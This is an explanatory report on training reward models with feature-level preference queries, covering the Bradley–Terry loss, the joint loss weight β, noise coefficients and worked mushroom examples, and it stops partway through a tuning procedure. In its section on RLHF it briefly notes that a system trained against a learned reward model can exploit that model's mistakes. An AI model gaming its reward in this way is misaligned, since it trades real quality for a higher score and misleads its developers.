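# Feature-level preference queries as an extra training signal for reward models

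## What is a feature-level preference query, and what is it for?

A feature-level preference query is a question about one property of the things a person is choosing between, such as their colour, price or tone. Researchers use the answers to train reward models, which are functions learned from human judgements that give each option a number meant to track how much people prefer it. The usual training data are judgements about whole options ("A is better than B"). Feature-level queries add judgements about individual properties, such as which option has the better colour or which property decided the choice.

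### Reward models and RLHF

Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method for language models into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers, the reward model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

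RLHF was behind ChatGPT's success and is now one stage in a longer training process. Another stage uses rewards that a program can compute, for instance by running code against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, recommends using a program wherever one can do the checking, because it takes little compute and returns the same score every time. Learned reward models are left for questions a program can't check, such as "is this response helpful?". These models are only approximations, and a system trained against one can end up exploiting its mistakes, so it is worth some effort to make them more accurate.

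### Why people compare instead of scoring

Some developers ask people for scores, say from 1 to 5, but comparisons are more common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and asked which clip was better. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Paid raters took three to five seconds on an average pair. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. It is hard to write a reward for backflips by hand.

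However, each answer carries very little information. Some early language-model projects had raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but as Lambert notes, the developers still reduced each mark to a simple choice between two responses before training.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the reward of option A. The model then sets

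P(A chosen over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, so the model predicts that the person will choose A about 88% of the time. If the rewards are equal, it predicts 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

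Training uses the formula in reverse, finding rewards that make the observed choices likely by minimising the loss −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) over all the pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the person picked A, as predicted, and 2.13 if they picked B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the predictions depend only on these differences, adding 100 to every reward would not change them, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

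The model also cannot fit every set of preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no choice of rewards will make it fit. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out which preference data can fit the model and what happens with the rest. When the data do not fit, training still aims at the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones.

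### Features and the linear reward

So far, this report has treated each option as a whole, with a single number. A feature is a named property of an option, with a value that the learner can compute or estimate. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the central work on this topic, used a mushroom-foraging task in which every mushroom has a texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) listed seven features for a self-driving car, including its speed and its distance from other cars.

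Both groups assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum over the features:

R(a) = θ₁R₁(a₁) + θ₂R₂(a₂) + … + θₙRₙ(aₙ).

Here a₁ is the option's value on the first feature, such as "green" for colour. The per-feature reward R₁(a₁) is the reward for being green, considered alone. The feature weight θ₁ determines how much colour counts in the total, and it can be negative.

A reward that is a sum over listed features cannot describe every preference. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no views about bounciness, colour or size. No sum over such features describes that person properly. Christiano and colleagues had dropped hand-written features and used a neural network to compute the reward from observations. Feature-level queries require a list of features again, since nobody can ask about colour unless colour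 is on the list. Robotics research has largely kept using such lists. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still use a linear reward and the Bradley–Terry model for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee, with features such as the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays.

### One answer, many explanations

A forager compares two mushrooms. Mushroom A is green, round and pleasant-smelling, and mushroom B is brown, flat and stinky. For simplicity, each of A's features has a per-feature reward of 1, and each of B's has a per-feature reward of 0. The forager answers "A is better".

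That answer fits a forager who cares only about colour, one who cares only about smell, or even one who dislikes round mushrooms but accepts A because of its colour and smell. In a second pair, C is green, round and stinky, while D is brown, flat and pleasant-smelling.

| Feature weights (colour, shape, smell) | Rewards of A and B | Chance of choosing A | Rewards of C and D | Chance of choosing C |
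|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 and 0 | 88% | 2 and 0 | 88% |
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 and 0 | 88% | 0 and 2 | 12% |
| 2, −1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 88% | 1 and 1 | 50% |

All three sets of weights give the first answer the same probability, so that answer doesn't distinguish between them. On the second pair, one set favors C, one favors D, and one gives each an equal chance. A reward model that learned the wrong weights would appear correct on the pair it had seen but fail on the next one.

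"A is better" means only that the three weights add up to more than zero. Peng and colleagues drew each of their simulated foragers' weights from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With that range, there are 125 possible sets of three weights. A is better under 53 of them, B is better under 53, and the two are equal under 19, so the answer "A is better" rules out a little over half of the sets.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, treat learning from comparisons this way. Each answer cuts the space of possible rewards, and only the rewards consistent with that answer remain. Their method asks only about pairs on which the remaining rewards disagree, because an answer they all predict rules none of them out. C and D are such a pair. If the forager picks C, 28 of the 53 candidates remain, and if the forager picks D, 18 remain.

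Collecting more example comparisons (judgements of which of two whole options is better) does narrow down what a person prefers. The argument for asking about features is that it may take fewer answers, or fewer pairs, to learn the same thing. Peng and colleagues point out that a comparison can show that one mushroom is tastier, but not that green mushrooms tend to be zestier. Two people can also want different things from the same mushroom, as when a chef looks for flavour and a collector for exotic looks.

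### The two kinds of question

A *feature comparison* is a judgement of which of two options is better on one named feature, ignoring the others. For a pair of emails, the question might be "Which of these has the better tone?" Peng and colleagues ask, "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" and then repeat the question for colour and each of the other features. Their formal definition does not allow ties, so a person who is indifferent to size must still choose one.

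A *feature-importance query* is a question about which feature was most responsible for a person's preference between two examples. Basu and colleagues ask which feature is "most responsible for the difference in" the person's preference between two drives. The person picks one feature, such as speed, from a list.

The answers carry different information, as the mushroom example shows. The forager in the last row of the table has weights of 2, −1 and 1. Feature comparisons between A and B would show that this forager prefers A's colour, B's shape and A's smell. If those three answers are free of error, they cut the 53 remaining candidates to 7. They show the direction of each preference but not its strength, because weights of 1, −1 and 2 would have produced the same answers.

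If the same forager were asked instead which feature mattered most, they would name colour. That single answer leaves 11 candidates, the ones in which colour counts more in A's favour than either of the other features does. These still include the first row of the table, in which shape doesn't matter, because the answer doesn't show whether the forager likes round mushrooms, dislikes them or doesn't care.

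A question about a feature isn't always better than a comparison of examples, though. The colour comparison alone would have left 34 candidates, more than either choice in the second example comparison left. Someone who has just picked the green mushroom is already fairly likely to prefer green. In this example, the reply about shape is the useful one because it goes against the overall choice.

### Where the idea came from

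Asking about features is older than RLHF. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, describe a system for sorting documents into topics that asked a human teacher whether a document belonged to a category and whether a word was relevant to it. Labelling a word took about a fifth as long as labelling a document, and people picked out more than half of the most relevant words. They also found that teachers can misjudge features they don't understand, which can happen with any feature question. In Reuters articles about company earnings, the string "ct" is a strong clue, but a teacher who doesn't know that it stands for "cents" may well reject it.

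In 2018, Basu and colleagues applied the idea to reward learning, using the feature-importance query and a simulated car. They credit earlier work on feature questions in classification and in teaching robots by demonstration. In 2024, Peng and colleagues added the feature comparison described here and trained on it with a joint loss, a weighted sum of one Bradley–Terry loss for whole examples and another for single features. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues listed feature questions among the ways to enrich comparisons but used a different method, in which the person still chooses the better of two whole movements and the robot indicates which features to watch while deciding.

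## How do feature comparisons enter the Bradley–Terry objective?

In their joint loss, Peng and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to the total rewards of two options, as usual, and also to each feature separately.

### The joint loss

Take two options, A and B. Write dⱼ for the gap between their per-feature rewards on feature j:

dⱼ = Rⱼ(A's value on feature j) − Rⱼ(B's value on feature j).

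The gap in total reward is the weighted sum of these gaps, D = θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂ + … + θₙdₙ.

The example loss is −log σ(D) if the person chose A and −log σ(−D) if they chose B. The feature loss has the same form, with the gap on one feature in place of the total. It is −log σ(dⱼ) if the person preferred A on feature j and −log σ(−dⱼ) if they preferred B. Peng and colleagues add this up over all the features and combine the two parts:

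joint loss = (1 − β) × example loss + β × feature loss.

The mixing weight β lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula is the ordinary reward-model training objective, and at 1 it leaves out the choice between whole options. Peng and colleagues used 0.5.

Adding the losses is statistically justified if a person's errors on the separate questions are independent, given the person's true rewards. The probability of all their answers is then the product of the individual probabilities, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the individual losses. At β = 0.5, the joint loss is half of that sum, so every answer has equal weight. Any other value of β gives one kind of answer more weight than the other.

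Ties need a separate rule. Peng and colleagues let a person call two mushrooms equally good, but their formula has terms only for "A is better" and "B is better", so a tied pair adds nothing to the loss. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) does use ties. In its experiments, a simulated robot arm learns how much a feature matters in a given situation. For example, distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. Users compared two situations on a single feature and could answer that they were equal. A tie counts as half an answer for each side, so the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two situations have equal scores. It rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2.

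### The network

The reward model has two linear stages. First, a separate predictor for each feature takes the option's value on that feature, such as "green", and outputs a per-feature reward. A final layer then multiplies each reward by its feature weight and adds the results. The predictors share no parameters, so an answer about colour can't change the predictor for smell.

The preferences a linear predictor can learn depend on how each feature is coded. If colour is coded as three yes-or-no inputs, one for each colour, the predictor has three coefficients and can rank the colours in any order. If height is coded as a single measurement, the predictor has only one coefficient, so it can learn that taller is better or that shorter is better, but not that medium is best.

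This design resembles a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates properties that people have named and then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied such networks on photographs of birds and on knee x-rays, where the network estimates properties such as "bone spurs" to predict the severity of arthritis. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the idea to reward models for text. Their reward is a weighted sum of ten concept scores, and they use labels for which of two responses does better on a concept such as helpfulness or coherence. They also train on both kinds of label together, weighted equally by default. Their concept weights depend on the user's prompt, so correctness can count for more in one conversation than in another,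 whereas Peng and colleagues learn a single set of weights for all mushrooms.

### One update, worked through

Suppose every feature weight is currently 1, and the gaps between mushrooms A and B are 0.8 for colour, −0.5 for shape and 0.1 for smell. The total gap is 0.4, so the model gives A a 60% chance of being chosen. The user prefers A overall, and prefers A's colour, A's shape and B's smell. The model was right about the overall choice and the colour, and wrong about the shape and the smell.

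The example loss is −log σ(0.4), or 0.513. The feature losses are 0.371 for colour, 0.974 for shape and 0.744 for smell, which add up to 2.090. With β at 0.5, the joint loss is 1.301.

Training uses the gradient of the loss to reduce it. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss as a product of two factors. The first is σ(gap) − 1, where the gap is the chosen option's reward minus the rejected one's. This factor is the rate at which the loss changes as the gap grows. It is negative, so increasing the gap lowers the loss, and its size is the probability that the model gave to the rejected option. The second factor is the gradient of the gap itself, which depends on how the network computes rewards.

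The model gave B a 40.1% chance, so the first factor for the example comparison is −0.401. Since every weight is 1, a small increase in any of the three gaps raises the total by the same amount. The gradient of the example loss with respect to each gap is therefore −0.401.

| Feature | Current gap | Gradient of example loss | Gradient of feature loss | Gradient of joint loss (β = 0.5) | Gap after one step |
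|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.8 | −0.401 | −0.310 | −0.356 | 1.156 |
| Shape | −0.5 | −0.401 | −0.622 | −0.512 | 0.012 |
| Smell | 0.1 | −0.401 | +0.525 | +0.062 | 0.038 |

The last column subtracts the joint gradient from the current gap. (Real training would use a much smaller step.)

The example comparison alone would have pushed all three features towards A by the same amount. After one full step, the smell gap would have gone from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the user prefers B's smell. This is the problem of one answer with many explanations again, because the comparison records that A won but not which of its features the user preferred.

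The feature answers redistribute that credit. Shape gets the largest update because the model was most wrong there. The two losses push the smell gap in opposite directions, and the feature loss has a slightly stronger effect. After this step, the smell gap still slightly favours A, but the total gap has grown to 1.21, so the example loss now has a smaller gradient. A second step takes the smell gap to −0.10, which has the correct sign.

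The table treats the gaps as numbers that training can change directly. In the network, training changes the predictors' parameters, which in turn change the gaps, so the units matter. If the price of a flight is entered in dollars and two flights differ by $200, the gradient on the price coefficient is 200 times as large as it would be for a $1 difference with the same error. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect in reward models for text. Among pairs that the model had misjudged by about the same amount, those whose internal representations were further apart produced larger updates. To correct for this, they scale the loss down for distant pairs and up for close ones. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead put all their features on a scale from 0 to 1.

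### Which answers train the feature weights?

The example update fixed the feature weights at 1. In practice the model has to learn them, and it isn't obvious from the published formulas which answers it uses to do so.

Peng and colleagues write the feature loss as a function of the whole reward model, including the feature weights θ. But the formula uses the per-feature reward, before the final layer multiplies it by θ. Their earlier workshop draft is clearer because it defines the feature loss as a function of the per-feature rewards alone. Taken literally, the formula means that the feature answers train the predictors but don't directly affect θ, which only the example comparisons train.

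This limits what the model can learn from the feature answers. Suppose a user always prefers green to brown and pleasant to stinky. The feature loss keeps falling as the two reward gaps widen, so no finite gap minimizes it, and the final gaps depend on how long training runs. The model learns the order of the values within each feature, but not whether this user would take a stinky green mushroom over a pleasant brown one. It can learn that trade-off between features only from choices between whole mushrooms.

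When the user chooses A, the gradient of the example loss on θⱼ is (σ(D) − 1) × dⱼ, so the update to each feature weight depends on dⱼ, the current gap on that feature. In the worked update, with β at 0.5, the gradients are −0.161 for colour, +0.100 for shape and −0.020 for smell. A full step would raise the colour weight to 1.16 and lower the shape weight to 0.90. The shape weight falls because the model still scores B higher on shape, even though the user has just said that A has the better shape. Once the shape predictor has learned this preference and the gap is positive, the same kind of choice will raise the weight.

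Training the predictors first is one way to avoid this false start. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use comparisons on single features to learn what each feature should measure, then learn θ from comparisons of whole situations. They describe θ in a linear reward as the trade-off between features.

Koh and colleagues compared the two schedules, although their concept labels were direct ratings or yes-or-no attributes instead of comparisons. In *sequential* training, the network learns the concepts first and then learns to combine them. In *joint* training, it minimises a weighted sum of both losses, so errors in the final prediction can also change the concept predictors. The two schedules had the same error on the x-rays. On the birds, which had to be sorted into 200 species, joint training was wrong 19.9% of the time and sequential training 24.3%.

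Peng and colleagues' description fits joint training best, though not perfectly. They say that each feature predictor is "trained independently without sharing parameters", which could mean that the example loss doesn't train the predictors. Each loss would then train separate parameters, and β would only change the size of the steps. But they tried several values of β and found that one worked consistently best, which is easier to explain if both losses trained the same predictors, as in the worked update.

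### Putting θ inside the feature loss

The alternative is to apply the Bradley–Terry model to each feature's full contribution to the reward, θⱼdⱼ. The chance that the user prefers A on feature j is then σ(θⱼdⱼ), and the answers to feature queries train both the predictors and the weights.

This would not change the table at the start of the worked update, because every weight is 1, but the weights would now get a second set of gradients. The combined gradient on the shape weight would rise from +0.100 to +0.256. Training would then correct the model's error on shape partly by raising the gap and partly by lowering the weight.

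Including θ in the feature loss matters more when people answer inconsistently. Suppose a user prefers the greener mushroom's colour 88% of the time and the more pleasant mushroom's smell 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to contributions of 2 and 0.5, so the colour difference counts four times as much as the smell difference. The feature answers therefore carry information about trade-offs. With θ outside the feature loss, the predictors could still learn gaps of 2 and 0.5, but the final layer could then rescale them without raising that loss.

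Whether that freedom is good depends on the person. Some people reliably prefer green but would give it up for a slightly better smell. With θ outside, the model can describe them with a large colour gap and a small colour weight, but with θ inside, their reliable answers about colour push colour's contribution up, and the example comparisons must pull it back down. The calculation from inconsistent answers works only if people are more consistent about the things that matter more to them. It also yields nothing for users who never make mistakes, like those Peng and colleagues simulated in their main experiments.

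### Why the sign of θ matters

The forager in the previous section had weights of 2 for colour, −1 for shape and 1 for smell. Because round had a higher per-feature reward than flat, the negative weight made roundness a drawback. If asked which mushroom has the better shape, this forager would naturally choose the flat one.

When the feature loss excludes θ, that answer trains the shape predictor to rate flat above round. Suppose the predictor gives flat a reward of 1 and round a reward of 0. The per-feature reward then already includes the dislike of round mushrooms, so the weight on shape should be +1. If it is still −1, the model reverses the preference a second time and gives round mushrooms the higher reward.

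Giving the shape weight the wrong sign makes the model mispredict the earlier pair, C and D. The forager is indifferent between the green, round, stinky C and the brown, flat, pleasant-smelling D. With a shape weight of +1, the gap is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the model correctly predicts a 50% chance of choosing C. With a weight of −1, the gap is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the predicted chance rises to 88%.

The wrong sign also makes the two losses conflict during training. Suppose the shape weight in the worked update were −1, making the total gap 1.4, and the user still preferred both A overall and A's shape. The example loss would have a gradient of +0.198 on the shape gap, which pushes the gap down, while the feature loss would have a gradient of −0.622, which pushes it up. Including θ in the feature loss removes this conflict. A's shape would already contribute +0.5, because the gap and the weight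 are both negative, and both losses would push the gap further down. Both losses would then depend only on the product of gap and weight, so flipping the signs of both factors would leave the losses unchanged.

Leaving θ outside and letting it take either sign also means that, strictly speaking, an answer about a feature with two values rules out no reward function, since the final layer can always reverse it. With three values, a complete ranking leaves two of the six possible orders, the stated one and its reverse. The answers may still help in practice if the weights start out positive and stay that way. Requiring the weights to be zero or more would prevent the final layer from reversing the answers.

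Peng and colleagues mention no such requirement, and the true weights of their simulated users could be negative. They don't say how a simulated user with a negative weight on shape answers a question about shape. If the simulation compares per-feature rewards before weighting, the user "prefers" the round mushroom even though roundness makes it worse for that user. The final layer then does need a negative weight, but the answer no longer means what a person's answer would mean.

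The wording of the question can determine the sign of a feature's weight. For verbosity, one of Laguna and colleagues' ten concepts, the weight should be negative for someone who likes short answers if the label records which response is *more* verbose. If the label instead records which response has the *better* length, it already includes the preference, so the weight should be positive.

### What linearity buys

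This method requires the reward to be a sum over features. Peng and colleagues point out that they use this assumption in the feature loss, because the model must be able to compute a separate reward for each feature. A network that takes in a whole mushroom and outputs one number has no separate reward for colour to compare with the user's answer about colour.

The sum also lets the model apply what it learns from one pair to others. In Peng and colleagues' task, mushrooms have six features with three possible values each, which makes 729 mushrooms and 265,356 possible pairs. But each feature has only three pairs of values to compare, or 18 across all six features. If green beats brown once, it beats brown in every pair, whatever the shapes and smells. A user who made no mistakes could rank every value of every feature by answering all six feature questions about just three well-chosen pairs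 of mushrooms. The example comparisons would then only be needed to determine how much each difference counts.

Feature labels can still be useful without this structure. Koh and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to predict the concepts as a side task, without requiring the final answer to depend on those predictions. This lowered the error from 17.5% to 16.2% on the birds, and slightly on the x-rays. But changing such a network's estimate of a concept doesn't change its final answer. In an additive reward model, correcting the reward for green immediately changes the score of every green mushroom, as long as colour has some weight.

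The drawback is that the model can't fit some preferences. Suppose a person always chooses footballs over basketballs but has no preference between their bounciness, colour or size, and picks at random on each feature because ties aren't allowed. The feature loss then pushes all three gaps towards zero, while the example loss pushes their total up. With every weight fixed at 1 and β at 0.5, training settles on a gap of about 0.59 for each feature. The model then predicts that the person will choose the football only 86% of the time. It also predicts a 64% preference for the football on each feature, although the person has no such preferences, and it would apply them to the next ball it scored.

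## How much weight should feature answers carry?

The football model can't exactly fit both the choices between whole options and the feature answers, and the mixing weight β determines how it divides the error between them. At β = 0, only the choices between whole options count, and at β = 1, only the feature answers do. In between, a higher β makes the predictors follow the feature answers more closely. At β = 1, if the feature loss doesn't include the feature weights θ, nothing trains them, so the trade-off between colour and smell stays where the starting weights put it.

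Peng and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 consistently worked best, but they give no scores for the other values they tried, so 0.3 might have been almost as good or much worse. The choice can matter a lot in other settings. In *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) trained one network to both label street scenes and estimate depth, and compared different fixed weights on the two losses. Depth error was about 16% higher with the worst weighting than with the best.

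### Why 0.5 is a natural choice

If a person's answers are independent given their rewards, the joint loss at β = 0.5 is half the negative log-likelihood of the whole data set. Halving a function doesn't move its minimum, so this loss is lowest at the rewards that make all the answers together most likely.

This argument assumes that both kinds of answer are equally noisy, since the same logistic function describes both. It also needs the independence assumption, which Basu and colleagues make and call a "design choice". Real people may break that assumption, since someone who has just chosen mushroom A may praise its colour and smell simply to be consistent. In the extreme case, all six feature answers only repeat the overall choice and add no information, but training counts that choice seven times. A value below 0.5 would partly correct for this.

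### Why 0.5 is not an even split

The feature loss has one term for each feature, so a pair of mushrooms with six features has six feature terms and one example term. Before training, when every gap is zero, each answer has a loss of 0.693. At β = 0.5, the example comparison then contributes 0.35 to the joint loss and the feature comparisons contribute 2.08, or 86% of the total. The two contributions would be equal if 1 − β = 6β, so β would be 1/7, or about 0.14. With eight features, as in Peng and colleagues' flight-booking task, β would be 1/9.

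A reported β therefore means little without its formula. If a programmer averages the feature losses instead of adding them, a β of 0.5 has the same effect as a β of 1/7 in Peng and colleagues' formula.

Some of the feature terms also have no effect on training. Each of the six mushroom features has three possible values, so two mushrooms drawn uniformly at random will match on about two features. If both are green, for example, the colour gap is zero whatever the predictor has learned, and the answer can't change it. On an average pair, only about four feature answers train the predictor.

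However, these totals exaggerate the influence of the feature answers, because each answer trains only one predictor, while the example comparison trains all six. If every feature weight is 1, the colour predictor receives one push from the overall choice and one from the colour answer, however many other features there are, so 0.5 does give an even split for an individual predictor.

The worked update in the previous section had three features, so balancing the two losses by number of terms would need β = 1/4. But on the three gaps, the gradient of the example loss had length 0.70 and that of the feature loss had length 0.87, so the two are already close to balanced at β = 0.5.

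Balanced gradients may be the better guide. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained vision networks on several tasks at once, using 19 different sets of fixed task weights. The sets that performed well tended to give the tasks gradients of similar length. On their similarity measure, where 1 means equal lengths, the worked update scores 0.98 at β = 0.5 and 0.71 at β = 1/4. The link between similar lengths and good performance is only a correlation, and it comes from networks whose tasks share most of their parameters, whereas the mushroom predictors share none.

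### Noise is a separate setting

People may answer one kind of question more reliably than another. The noise coefficient κ represents this reliability inside the logistic function, making the chance of preferring A σ(κ × gap). At κ = 0 every answer is a guess, and at a large κ almost every answer follows the person's reward. The mixing weight β multiplies the loss after the logistic function has been applied. Lowering either κ or β usually reduces the influence of the feature answers, but the two can lead to different rewards.

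Suppose some pairs of mushrooms differ only in colour, the true gap is 3, and the colour weight is fixed at 1. A user choosing between whole mushrooms picks the green one 95% of the time, which is σ(3). The form for feature questions is confusing, so when asked about colour alone, the same user picks green only 73% of the time, which is σ(1). The feature answers therefore have a κ of 1/3.

If κ is set to 1 for both, the learner fits a single gap to two different rates. With equal numbers of answers and β at 0.5, the best fit is the average rate of 84%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.67.

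| β | Gap learned with κ = 1 for both | Gap learned with κ = 1/3 for feature answers | Standard error with the correct κ, after 100 answers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.47 |
| 1/7 | 2.46 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.68 |

The two gap columns show what the learner would find with unlimited data. Lowering β reduces the error in the first column, but only β = 0 removes it, which discards the feature answers. With the correct κ, both losses have their minimum at 3, so the learner can use all the answers without bias.

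The correct κ also adjusts the influence of each answer. When two mushrooms are almost equally good, a feature answer here carries one-ninth as much information about the gap as an example answer. At a gap of 3, it carries nearly half as much because the example answer, a choice between whole mushrooms, has become so predictable. No single β can reproduce both ratios.

In Peng and colleagues' network, the final layer can make part of the adjustment that κ would make. For example, the colour predictor can learn a gap of 1 from the noisy answers, and the colour weight can rise to 3 to match the overall choices. A separate coefficient matters more if the feature weights are fixed or included in the feature loss.

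In *uncertainty weighting*, Kendall and colleagues start with a noise coefficient inside the function, then move it outside as a weight on the loss. Moving it is an approximation that is exact only at κ = 1, but they chose it because it is simpler and gave better results. An added penalty keeps the weights from falling to zero. In the colour example, the feature loss would still be lowest at a gap of 1, whatever weight the method learned.

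### Estimating the noise

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated a separate coefficient, κ, for each type of feedback. They gave people a known reward function, asked them to answer according to it, and found the κ that best explained their mistakes. Their simulations used five answers for each of four known reward functions. They studied comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, but the same method should work for feature comparisons. Peng and colleagues' user study already had participants answer according to reward functions the researchers supplied.

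When the estimate of κ is uncertain, guessing low is safer. Suppose a user mistakenly picks the worse of two options that differ by 2. The true reward function gives that answer a probability of 12% at κ = 1 but only 0.25% at κ = 3, so at the higher value a single slip nearly rules out the true reward function. Setting κ too low does less damage. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person makes no errors, the true reward function is among the best fits at any value of κ. Basu and colleagues assumed 2.5 for their feature-importance answers, although pilot data suggested 3.8, and in their simulations, assuming users were noisier than they were did little harm.

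The coefficient κ also depends on how researchers ask the question. In Basu and colleagues' pilot, κ for comparisons of whole drives was 1.6 when they were presented alone and 5.65 when paired with a feature question. Calibration should therefore use the same format as the real questions. Even then, κ only describes errors that look random. Fitting κ did not help when Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

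### When the additive model is right

If the reward really is a sum over the listed features, and the noise coefficients are correct, β affects only how fast the estimate settles. With enough answers of both kinds, every β between 0 and 1 leads to the same preferences. As the last column of the table shows, using the feature answers at β = 0.5 lowers the standard error from 0.47 to 0.39. Without them, the learner would need about 48% more example comparisons to do as well.

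In this case, β = 0.5 is the most efficient choice because it gives each answer the weight its likelihood implies. A poor choice of β wastes some answers but doesn't cause a permanent error.

### When the additive model is wrong

Suppose a forager prefers green to brown and pleasant smells to stinky ones, but gets ill from green mushrooms that smell pleasant. Given a green mushroom that smells pleasant and a brown one that stinks, the forager prefers the colour and smell of the first but always chooses the second. No sum of feature scores with positive weights can fit all three answers.

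With both weights fixed at 1, training on this pair gives the following results:

| β | Gap on each feature, in A's favour | Predicted chance of choosing B | Predicted chance of preferring A's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.79 | 83% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 8% | 77% |

The true figure in both prediction columns is 100%. When feature answers carry a weight of 0.2, the model gets the overall choice right and both features wrong. At 0.8, it gets both features right and the overall choice wrong. At 0.5, the two losses cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from the pair, and more answers of the same kind would not help.

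Allowing negative weights would let the model fit this pair but cause errors on other pairs. The model would score a brown, stinky mushroom higher than a green, stinky one, although this forager wouldn't prefer the brown one.

If the reward model's job is to rank whole options, mistakes about whole options usually matter more than mistakes about individual features. This is a reason to set β, the weight on feature answers, below 0.5 when those answers often conflict with preferences between whole options. But a low β loses some of the speed that feature answers were meant to provide.

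Statisticians face a similar trade-off when they trust the model for one source of data but doubt the model for a second. They can use both sources in full, or prevent the second from affecting the parameters that the two share. In *Semi-Modular Inference*, Carmona and Nicholls (2020) proposed an intermediate setting that reduces the second source's influence without removing it. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that this can work better than either extreme when the doubtful model is only slightly wrong, because the model adds a little bias but the extra data may reduce random error by more.

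In that work, the influence setting runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The ratio β/(1 − β) plays a similar role in the joint loss and reaches 1 at β = 0.5, so doubts about the additive model are a reason to try values of β between 0 and 0.5. The best β should also fall as data accumulate, because more answers reduce random error but not bias. A β that works well with 20 pairs may be too high with 2,000.

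### Can training choose β by itself?

Simply training β along with everything else would fail. For any given model, the joint loss is linear in β, so putting all the weight on the smaller loss minimises it. In the worked update, the example loss was 0.513 and the feature loss was 2.090, so training would push β towards 0. This would discard the feature answers because they were harder to fit, even though they were the ones that corrected the model's mistakes. Kendall and colleagues' penalty avoids this kind of collapse.

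Researchers have proposed many other ways to adjust loss weights during training, but *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights matched the adaptive methods it tested on a range of language and vision tasks. It also reported that earlier comparisons had often used badly tuned baselines.

Yang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of weights can matter. On one set of street scenes with three tasks, a network with equal weights did 10.6% worse on average than separate networks for each task. Uncertainty weighting reduced the gap to 5.7%, while GradNorm, which keeps the tasks' gradients at similar lengths, increased it to 12.1%. The best of 20 sets of fixed weights did 1.4% better than separate networks. On a second driving data set, equal weights did only 1.1% worse than separate networks.

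A search can take many training runs, and *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) points out that the number grows with the number of tasks. Trying five values of a single β takes five runs, but trying every combination of five values for six separate feature losses would take 15,625. This is a practical reason to keep one β, even if people answer some feature questions better than others.

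Searching for the weight is better than copying it from another reward model, because the losses differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add a loss on attribute scores without a weighting coefficient. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a loss on people's stated reasons a weight of 0.2.

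Recent work on reward models also supports tuning the weight. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) combined 45,000 human preference labels with 110,000 labels from a language model. With equal weights, the mixture did no better than the human labels alone. When they tuned the weights on a small, trusted set of comparisons, the mixture beat both sources. This evidence is indirect, because they gave each training example its own weight, which is far more flexible than a single β, and all their labels were about whole responses.

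### A procedure for tuning β

The simplest approach is to choose the β that best predicts example comparisons the model hasn't seen:

1. Set aside some pairs before training, along with all their feature answers.
2. Estimate κ for each kind of question from calibration answers. If that isn't possible, assume that the feature answers are fairly noisy.
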